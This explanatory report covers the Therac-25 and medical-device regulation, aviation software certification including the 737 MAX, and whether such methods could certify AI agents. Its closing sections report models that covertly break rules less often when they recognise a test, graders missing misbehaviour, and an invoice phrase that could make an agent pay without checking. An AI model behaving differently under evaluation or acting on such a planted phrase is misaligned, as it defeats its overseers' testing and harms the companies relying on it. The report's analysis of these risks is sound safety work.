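The 1990 Act gives hospitals ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Cooper (1991), in *New Law Requires Hospitals to Report Device-Related Injuries and Deaths*, told anaesthetists that this duty would begin on November 28, 1991, whether or not the FDA had finished its detailed regulations. If it had applied in 1985, Marietta, Hamilton's American counterparts and Yakima would have had to file a report once they suspected the machine. That might not have helped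 much at Yakima, where AECL had persuaded the staff not to suspect it.

Of these measures, AECL would most obviously have failed design controls. In 1987, its manager told users that the company had tested the latest changes but had not documented the tests, and that an independent evaluation of the software "might not be possible".

IEC 62304 puts software in class A if its failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause an injury that is not serious, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class C requires the most work, including a detailed design for each unit of the software. When choosing a class under the 2006 version, the manufacturer had to assume a 100 percent probability that the software would fail, whereas AECL had assumed one in 100 billion. A hardware safeguard could then lower the class by one step, so the same code might have been in class C on the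 Therac-25 and class B on the Therac-20.

Cybersecurity is now a large part of medical-device rules. Since 2023, American law has required makers of connected devices to plan how they will find and patch vulnerabilities. The FDA issued its latest guidance on the subject on February 3, 2026, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber. The company also warns against claiming that today's standards would have prevented every Therac-25 failure.

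There is little evidence that the Therac-25 accidents led to these rules, though people often describe the rules as their legacy. Leveson and Turner write that the FDA had moved to improve reporting and to include software in its procedures "since" the events, but they don't say that the accidents caused these changes. They thank an FDA official for reviewing their article, so they were in a position to know of a closer connection. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) attributes the 1990 Act to hospitals' general failure to report problems and does not single out the Therac-25. When the FDA introduced design controls, it cited its own study of recalls from 1983 to 1989, which had traced about 44 percent of the quality problems to device design.

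The Therac-25 was a small part of that record. GAO's 1989 report lists it as one of 48 recalls in the most serious category between fiscal years 1983 and 1988, out of 1,635 recalls in total. Concern about unreliable medical computers also predated the accidents. In an earlier report, GAO estimated that about 30 types of computerized device had caused problems, and the FDA official in charge of problem reporting estimated that nine cases went unreported for every one reported. The Therac-25 probably made the case for regulation more vivid, and it has been a standard example in engineering courses, but much of this regulation might have come without it.

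### Were flawed designs curbed?

The best-documented success is the Therac-25 itself, which regulators found a way to make safe enough to use even though its software was untrustworthy. Results across the industry are much less impressive.

Manufacturers reported more problems, but the FDA still didn't get the early warning that Congress wanted. GAO found that manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years. But the FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the problems promptly. A regulator with more reports than it can follow up is in a similar position to an operator who sees 40 malfunctions a day.

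Software recalls also continued. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA reported that software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls it analysed from 1992 to 1998, or 7.7 percent. Of those 242, 192 came from defects that manufacturers introduced when they changed the software after its first release. This is a problem for applying Gabriel's sequence to medicine, because improving programs after they had spread introduced most of the faults behind these software recalls. The 1996 rule covers design changes partly for this reason, but most of these recalls came too early for it to have had much effect.

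The new rules were not well suited to preventing the kind of radiotherapy accidents that came later. In Panama in 2000 and 2001, staff at a cancer hospital used planning software that allowed for up to four metal blocks to shield healthy tissue. They wanted to use five and found a way to enter them as one. The program accepted the entry and calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been. Nobody had required the program to reject such an entry, so it could have passed a test against its specification. The resulting treatments overexposed 28 patients, and investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed at least five deaths to the radiation. Prosecutors charged three of the hospital's physicists.

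In 2005, a computer crashed while staff at St. Vincent's Hospital in New York were saving a treatment plan. The instructions for the metal leaves that shape the beam were lost, and the machine treated a man's throat and neck with the leaves wide open in three sessions before anyone realised. He died two years later. As at Tyler, the machine had no safeguard that stopped the beam when its settings and hardware did not match the treatment.

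These cases do not show that radiotherapy became more dangerous. SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, an article in a systems engineering encyclopedia, puts the number of medical radiation machines in the United States at about 1,000 in 1985 and 4,450 in 2009, so one would expect more accidents even if each machine had become safer.

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, are better evidence that flawed designs can still spread widely. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with them between 2005 and 2009, including many injuries and deaths, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Software was a common cause, though some problems were mechanical or electrical. One pump registered a single key press as several, which can turn a dose of 1 into a dose of 11. In 2010 the FDA ordered the manufacturer Baxter to recall and destroy its Colleague pumps, after trying since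 1999 to get their faults corrected. As many as 200,000 of them were in use, compared with a total of eleven Therac-25s.

Leveson became more critical of the FDA between 1993 and 2017. In 1993 she and Turner called the agency's response, once it got involved, "impressive" considering how little experience it had with computerized devices. In 2017 Leveson repeated the praise but added that "later follow-through was weak, as is current regulation of medical device software". She thinks the FDA puts more effort into collecting reports of accidents with linear accelerators than into preventing them.

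The two judgements are compatible, because it is easier to respond to a known danger than to anticipate the next one. By May 1986 the FDA knew which machine was hurting people and, from a physicist's demonstration, how. It questioned AECL persistently and in detail. Even so, the praise seems a little generous. The FDA let hospitals keep using the machine for nine months after declaring it defective, and the sixth patient received his overdose during that time. There was a case for waiting, since the machines were also treating cancer. The one in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. Leveson and Turner say there is no simple way to decide when to forbid a device that also saves lives.

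Her 2017 criticism goes beyond the FDA. She writes that almost all accidents involving software still come from flawed requirements, while nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. A manufacturer can therefore follow such a standard carefully and still build the wrong thing. Standards are also slow to change, the companies that must follow them help write them, and some manufacturers feel they have done enough once they comply. She would put more effort into hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, before anyone writes the software.

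She also reports that engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software, in aircraft and nuclear plants as well as medicine, and still rely on calculated probabilities like AECL's. She writes that in every accident involving software she had studied over 30 years, someone had used such a calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Her counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only checkable evidence, such as measurements and test results, and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. In the 54 years between then and her article, it lost none certified under SUBSAFE. However, the Navy is both customer and inspector, and can pay for a level of care that a hospital supplier's competitors might not match.

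Her judgement that little had changed is probably too harsh on how software is developed. A company today would find it very hard to get clearance for a radiotherapy machine whose software had one author, no specification and no test plan. But the rules have worked better at making manufacturers document their designs than at keeping dangerous designs off the market.

By November 2024 the FDA had authorized about 950 medical devices that use AI, most through the 510(k) route. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that only 60 of these devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and devices whose makers had not reported any clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. A recall often means no more than a software update, but the early recalls suggest that hospitals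 and patients still find many of the faults that clearance misses. The FDA has begun to make repairs after release easier. Since 2024 its guidance has let the maker of an AI-enabled device describe future changes in advance, along with how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application for each one.

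## How does aviation certify software, and how well has it worked?

Aviation has been very good at making software do what its designers specified, but less good at specifying the right thing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, find no accident of a modern aircraft caused by a failure to verify software against its specification. They trace software failures to flawed requirements. One such failure, in Boeing's 737 MAX, killed 346 people.

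### Software as part of an aircraft

A civil aircraft may not fly in the United States without an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate, then checks that each aircraft matches it. The FAA issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, according to the National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*. It issues no separate certificate for software. It reviews an autopilot's code only as part of a particular aircraft, and must review the same code again if it is used in another aircraft.

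Many dangers come from interactions between parts of an aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) mentions an incident in which false signals about a thrust reverser, which helps an aircraft brake after landing, caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off, when the aircraft needs the extra lift they provide at low speed. Someone who had examined only the reverser or only the slats could easily have missed the connection.

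### From hazards to failure rates

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it shouldn't. The last two are often worse than the first. If the hazard is a fire in the cargo hold, they may add a system that detects and puts out fires. They then have to ask what happens if that system fails and what new hazards it creates. They repeat this process until the design settles.

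Each possible failure then gets a severity class, which limits how often it may happen. Under DO-178, a set of guidelines from the aviation standards body RTCA, the class also sets a level for any software that could cause the failure. The severity descriptions below are condensed from Rushby and EEJournal (2007).

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in the 1992 version of DO-178 |
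|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: the crew may be unable to do its job, or some people aboard die or suffer serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major: a significant but smaller loss of safety | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | May be more frequent | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Under another rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This rule turned out to matter a great deal for the 737 MAX.

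The figure of one in a billion looks arbitrary, but Rushby gives two ways to derive it. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, or 100 in all. If people expect none of these to happen in the lifetime of the whole fleet, each can have a rate of at most about

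1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in a billion per hour.

The other derivation starts from the record of older aircraft, which had little software. They had a serious accident about once every million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one every 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 possible failures again gives a limit of one in a billion hours for each. On this reading, the limit was meant to ensure that the new technology would be no worse than the old.

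Fleets have since outgrown the first calculation. A type with 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 375 million hours. If each of the 100 failures happened as often as the limit allows, that type would be expected to have nearly 40 catastrophes. Real aircraft have far fewer, so most of their systems must fail much less often than the limit allows. Regulators have kept the limit anyway, as an aid to engineering judgement.

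### What level A demands

DO-178 lists objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting software, but no failure rates. It leaves the choice of method mostly to the developer. A higher level adds objectives and requires people independent of the development team to carry out more of them.

At level A, the developer must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts as a fault even if it works perfectly. Much ordinary software would fail for this reason alone.

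Level A also demands an unusually thorough kind of testing, modified condition/decision coverage. For every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Take a made-up rule that allows reverse thrust only if

the aircraft is on the ground AND (the left wheels are turning OR the right wheels are turning).

Four tests are enough:

| Test | On the ground | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust |
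|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four. For a decision with ten conditions, this kind of coverage needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

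The developer has to derive these tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. Rushby thinks the benefits go beyond the testing itself, because this forces people to write requirements nearly as detailed as the program and exposes code that no requirement should cause to run.

In the United States, the person who checks that all this happened often works for the company. The FAA appoints experienced engineers in the industry to review work on its behalf, so that its own staff can concentrate on the most critical matters. Rushby concedes that this looks like "the fox guarding the henhouse", but he argues that an insider may know the system much better than a visiting official, and that the FAA could not otherwise supply enough reviewers.

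Rushby writes that DO-178 eliminates coding defects "at great cost". Bloomfield and Rushby call the methods slow and expensive even though they are quite elementary, mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing. The industry pays mostly for a very large amount of careful, skilled checking.

### DO-178 came before any software crash

RTCA issued the first version of DO-178 in November 1981, a year before the Therac-25 went on sale and more than three years before its first known overdose. No crash caused by software seems to have prompted the standard either.

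The people involved gave other reasons. In *Software Specs* (2005), Watrous, then RTCA's president, recalls that software had entered aircraft in the 1970s and that by the end of the decade regulators needed guidance the industry would accept. In the circular that introduced DO-178, the FAA wrote that designers were starting to use microcomputers and would use many more. *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications*, an FAA handbook by Hitt, Webb and colleagues (1983), reports that in the summer of 1975 the FAA and NASA began planning joint research on how to check digital flight controls. They held a workshop the following April "in anticipation of the widespread introduction of such systems". None of the three sources mentions a crash caused by software, and at least one probably would have if a crash had started the work.

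Besides safety, the FAA wanted to avoid delays in certification and "inordinate costs to industry", according to Hitt and colleagues. Manufacturers had as much reason to want an agreed procedure, because they could not sell an aircraft with a digital autopilot until they had satisfied the FAA that it was safe. An existing rule required that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", whether the aircraft's equipment used cables, valves or code. DO-178 offered manufacturers one acceptable way to meet that rule for software.

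### The crashes behind the approval requirement

Crashes did lead to that older requirement. In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military aircraft and sell rides in it. Time's *Dangerous Gypsies* reported that in 1922, established companies, which had repair shops and a system of inspection, flew half of the country's 1,200 civilian aircraft and had 12 accidents, while itinerant pilots had 122. Poor equipment and lack of inspection were among the causes. In 1923, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 179 accidents in travelling air shows killed 85 people.

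The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a profile of the first federal aviation regulator, says that businesses with an interest in air transport pressed the government to set safety standards. They could hardly build airlines if the public thought flying was a stunt. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* adds a political reason. President Coolidge feared what a congressional committee might recommend, so he hurriedly set up his own board, which proposed that the government inspect and certify aircraft. The Air Commerce Act followed in May 1926. The deaths were therefore one of several causes, though there would have been much less debate without them.

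The first requirements for certifying aircraft were modest. In 1927, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, a manufacturer had to submit drawings, a description of the engine and structure, and a signed stress analysis. An inspector then compared the aircraft with the drawings, and a test flight followed.

Later crashes made the system stronger. The government at first published detailed accident reports, but after the industry objected, it kept its findings about individual accidents secret and released only statistics. In *The "Rock"*, Johnson (2000) describes a federal inspector who let a company clear away a wreck in 1930, explaining, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public". The secrecy ended after a crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the country. A series of midair collisions led Congress to create the FAA in 1958, according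 to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

Aviation acted before software caused accidents, but it had spent fifty years building the regulatory system that let it do so. By the 1970s, the law already barred manufacturers from selling an aircraft with new technology until they had persuaded a regulator that it was safe, and the regulator had engineers who could judge the evidence.

### How good the record is

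Higgins, in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, puts a passenger's current risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Software is part of the reason the risk is so low. Crashes in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground used to cause half of all aviation deaths, and Rushby reports that a software-based warning system has largely ended them.

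Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Levy and Perl (2026) still say in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Their claim is true only if "failure" means that the software did not meet its requirements.

A crash in Warsaw in 1993 shows how much that definition leaves out. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Its software blocked reverse thrust until there was weight on the wheels on both sides, a sensible precaution against reversing the engines in the air. But the wheels on one side touched down about nine seconds before those on the other. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had worked as its designers intended, so tests derived from the requirements, like the four for reverse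 thrust above, would have passed without revealing that the requirements were wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby's finding is limited in the same way. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the aircraft's surroundings to making the overall case that the aircraft is safe. They know of no accident caused by the seventh step, in which engineers verify that the system meets its safety requirements. The failures come from the fifth step, in which people check that those requirements cover every hazard, and often from the steps before it. These steps depend most on human judgement.

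It is unclear how much DO-178 contributed to the good record. The limits on failures are probabilities, but the objectives for software concern correctness, and it isn't obvious how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate. Andy German, who examined finished aircraft code with automated analysis tools, reported no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B code.

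Rushby suggests thinking about the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Then

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect.

Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it sets the last term to 1 and depends entirely on the chance that the software is imperfect. For level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, DO-178 would have to reduce that chance to about one in a billion. Rushby doesn't believe it does. Software has played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, which suggests a failure rate of perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which may bring the chance that imperfect software fails below one in 1,000. In that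 case DO-178 may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000, which is still impressive but far from one in a billion.

Other factors probably help keep aviation software safe. Investigators study every accident and publish what they find. Passenger aircraft are rather alike and change slowly, so one standard suits most of them. A few experienced companies do most of the work, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally watched their suppliers closely. In 2011, Rushby worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety and supervising them less. He concluded that the system seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why.

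### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more economical version of the A320. Its new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

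As first designed, MCAS could act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a high angle of attack and a strong acceleration, and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. From then on, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS, which used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors on any flight.

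The rule against single failures did not prevent this because it covers only failures ranked as catastrophic. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two levels lower. It assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within a few seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a broken sensor would also set off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

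On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and survived. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

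The FAA approved MCAS without its engineers fully understanding how powerful the system had become. It had delegated much of the review, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, to a unit of Boeing employees. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to present the new aircraft as much like the old one, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Rushby's defence of delegation, that insiders know the system best, holds only if they can act on what they know.

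The second crash is harder to excuse, because the danger was known by then. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way as the first, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA grounded it on March 13, after most other regulators. By then the MAX had flown very roughly a million hours, so its rate of catastrophic failure was more than a thousand times the limit.

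The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Besides the losses of about $20 billion that Carlsmith cites, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Most of the settlement was compensation for airlines, and $244 million was a criminal penalty.

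Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each employee who reviews designs on its behalf. It may not delegate the review of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. That check addresses the mistaken assumption about pilots that made MCAS look safe enough to depend on one sensor.

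The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. Experts appointed under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture, and that employees who reviewed designs for the FAA could still face retaliation. While the experts were finishing their work, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some of its new aircraft, in alternate weeks. A judge dismissed the criminal case that November at the Justice Department's request. In 2026 airlines around the world are flying the MAX.

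### The A320 recall

Airbus and its regulator acted much faster in 2025. On October 30, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers. The weakness was in a recent version of that computer's software.

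On November 28 Airbus announced that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed a correction. The European regulator ordered airlines to make the correction before carrying passengers again. For most aircraft this meant restoring the previous software version, which took two or three hours. By December 1 fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

This is repair after release, as in Gabriel's account of Unix, and it worked because of arrangements that most software lacks. Airlines had to report the incident, and investigators could examine the aircraft. The regulator knew who operated every affected aircraft and could ground it, so no operator could put off the update. Schneier says a quarter of ordinary users put off updates forever. There was also an earlier version that people trusted. The weakness had still passed certification, and it was introduced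 in an update, as were most of the software faults behind medical-device recalls in the 1990s.

### Competition and safety

In 2020 Will Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little sign that competition was eroding aviation's safety arrangements as companies adopted AI, according to Gupta's (2020) summary of Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*. Although airlines have thin profits and safety work is expensive, Hunt found, if anything, a slow race to the top. Companies were using AI to plan routes, predict maintenance needs and advise people, but were holding it back from flight control until regulators had agreed on standards.

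Aviation companies avoid competing on safety partly because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. When Airbus ran an advertisement hinting that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected strongly and Airbus withdrew it. Higgins describes how airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997, agreeing not to compete on safety and to share their data, including anonymous reports from staff.

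Hunt's conclusion depends on what people in the industry told him, and the MAX does not fit it perfectly. Boeing competed on fuel efficiency, delivery dates and the cost of training pilots, and those pressures affected safety even though Boeing did not advertise a less safe aircraft or set out to build one. The study is better evidence that aviation companies are cautious about technology they know is unproven than that they notice the risk in changes they consider small.

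### What strictness costs

The standards change slowly. RTCA began revising DO-178 in March 2005, and Watrous expected the new version in 2008, but RTCA didn't publish it until 2011. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to prove mathematically that some programs met their requirements, which can give stronger evidence than testing. Rushby explains that companies found it hard to get credit for such proofs because so much of the 1992 version asked specifically for tests.

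Slow approval also postpones income. Gupta gives this as one reason automation has come slowly to aviation, since many companies cannot wait years for a return. A large manufacturer can bear the cost because it can spread it over hundreds or thousands of expensive aircraft, but a company that makes instruments for small private aircraft cannot.

In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress found that the average small aircraft in the United States was 40 years old and that regulatory barriers were discouraging investment in new designs. In 2014, the FAA made angle-of-attack indicators easier to approve for small aircraft. These instruments warn pilots that they are close to a stall. Military aircraft had used them for decades, but many private pilots had flown without one. A general rewrite of the rules for small aircraft took effect in 2017.

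A made-up example shows how a strict limit on failures can lead to more deaths. Suppose small aircraft have 10 fatal crashes per million hours, and a new warning device would prevent two of them. A cheap version would also cause one crash per million hours by failing, so it would prevent one overall. A version certified to one dangerous failure in a billion hours would prevent nearly two, but it is far more expensive. If half of all owners would buy the cheap device but only a tenth would buy the expensive one, the cheap device would prevent 0.5 crashes per million hours across the fleet, and the expensive one about 0.2.

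The FAA had accepted reasoning of this kind in 1999, when it set a separate limit for the smallest single-engine aircraft. In poor visibility, these aircraft had a fatal accident about once every 10,000 hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or about one every 100,000 hours. Dividing that rate among ten possible failures allows each to occur once in a million hours, a limit a thousand times more lenient than the one for airliners.

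## Can certification methods be applied to AI agents?

Regulators could apply certification methods to an agent that has a narrow job and firm limits on what it can do. Nobody has shown how to apply them to a general-purpose agent that takes vague instructions and uses whatever tools its user connects. Well before testing a system, aviation engineers describe where it will work and what it must never do, but the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't fully know either.

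### The eight steps

The table applies Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps of safety engineering to an autopilot and to an imaginary office agent that can read a company's email, edit its files and pay its bills.

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, trained pilots, sensors and the ways they fail | Any website, file or person the agent may meet, including people who try to trick it |
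| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | "Deal with my inbox" |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The aircraft pitches down without a command | Wrong payments, leaks, deleted files, and whatever may follow from the next request |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Limits on failure rates; no single fault may cause a catastrophe | A payment limit is easy to state, but "do not mislead customers" is not |
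| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | Difficult, and the step where aviation has failed | Impossible while the list of hazards is open-ended |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Engineers write a detailed design | Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as a design |
| 7. Verify that the system meets its requirements | Code reviews, automated analysis and tests | Mostly tests of behaviour |
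| 8. Make the overall case for safety | Draws on all the earlier work | Has a gap wherever the earlier work does |

The steps in the first five rows are hard because the agent is general-purpose. A company that trains a model doesn't know what its customers will use it for, so Bloomfield and Rushby think whoever builds a particular product on the model has to do these steps. Specification and verification would be a problem even for a network with only one job, because developers often cannot explain how a trained network works.

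Nuclear engineers also cannot list every event a plant might face. They choose the worst events they consider credible, such as the largest tsunami, and design the plant to survive them. This works because a plant that withstands a large wave will usually withstand a smaller one. The emails an agent might receive have no such scale of severity, since a short, polite email may do more damage than many angry ones.

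Agents also break assumptions that ordinary software testing relies on. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents. It points out that the same test can give different results on different days, and that an agent can fail because of how its planning, memory and tools interact, even if each part works on its own. An agent's behaviour can also drift as its memory fills up. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time, compared with 105 on evaluating its behaviour.

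Supporters of a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI" hope to replace much of this testing with proof. They want to write a formal model of the world and a formal safety specification, then use a verifier to show that an AI system meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to the weak methods they find in companies' safety frameworks, but they note that it covers only three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis and the check on the requirements, which are among the steps they consider most likely to go wrong.

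### How much testing would be enough?

If nobody can check an agent's design, tests have to supply most of the evidence. Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate *r* per hour. The chance that it gets through *N* hours without a failure is about

*e*^(−*rN*).

This falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. After *N* hours without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

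*r* ≤ 3 / *N*.

The limit for catastrophic failures on airliners is one in a billion hours. To show that it meets this limit, an agent would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. A million copies running in parallel would each need 3,000 hours, or 125 days.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because the systems were so expensive. An AI agent is much easier to copy. At an assumed $1 an hour, 3 billion hours of testing would cost $3 billion, which a few companies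 could pay.

Systems that act rarely are easier to test. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years for a system that acts ten times a second to 1.3 years for one that acts once a day. An agent that approves one large payment a day might be testable in this way, but only if the tester can judge each decision quickly and correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that two decades of cheaper computing have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubts now concern the simulator and the method of judging the results. For agents, the judge is often another AI model, and OpenAI's graders missed some of the misbehaviour in the cases it published.

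The same two researchers had earlier worked out what a clean record tells someone who starts with no opinion about a program. In Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the chance that a program which has run for *N* hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

*N* / (*N* + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. Anyone confident that it will last the million hours must have been nearly as confident before the test. In aviation, some of that earlier confidence comes from using simple designs that change little from one generation to the next. Developers of AI agents do not have such designs.

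Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time much. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the record of one program from which testers had removed six bugs. They projected that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs, but that finding the last of these would take hundreds of thousands of years. Testing tends to find common faults early, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new and worse fault, so testers can't just add the failure-free hours before a fix to those after it.

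But many jobs don't need an airliner's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If people make a particular serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, an agent that completes 3,000 representative tasks without making it probably makes it less often than they do. That much testing is realistic, and it may be enough for a lot of office work. It is not enough where one mistake could be catastrophic, or where so many copies are running that even a small rate of harm adds up to more than people will accept.

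### What a million copies would miss

The 125-day test works only if it resembles real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. An agent with a perfect record on one set of prompts may therefore do much worse on another set that a person would consider equivalent.

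Running more copies does not help with a condition that none of them encounters. When a manufacturer tests a million light bulbs, each bulb wears out in its own way, so the sample gives a good idea of how long other bulbs will last. A million copies of an agent, however, all have the same weights. Suppose that a certain phrase in an invoice makes the agent pay it without checking, and that no test invoice contains the phrase. Even 3 billion hours of testing without a failure would provide no evidence about the phrase. After release, a criminal who discovers it can send it to every company that uses the agent. Some failures may also take time to develop. If an agent goes wrong only after accumulating memories for six months, a test that runs each copy for 125 days will not reveal the problem.

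The result also applies only to the version tested. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) lists a fixed configuration among the conditions for such a bound. If a developer released a new model every three months, each would be out of date before its test was over. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not control when the model changes. With ordinary code, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one part of the program and retest only that part, but retraining a model to correct one fault can alter unrelated behaviour.

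### Agents that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. An aircraft part cannot detect a test, but a language model may find clues in an invented company name or a temptation that seems too convenient. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that models covertly broke rules less often when they identified the situation as a test.

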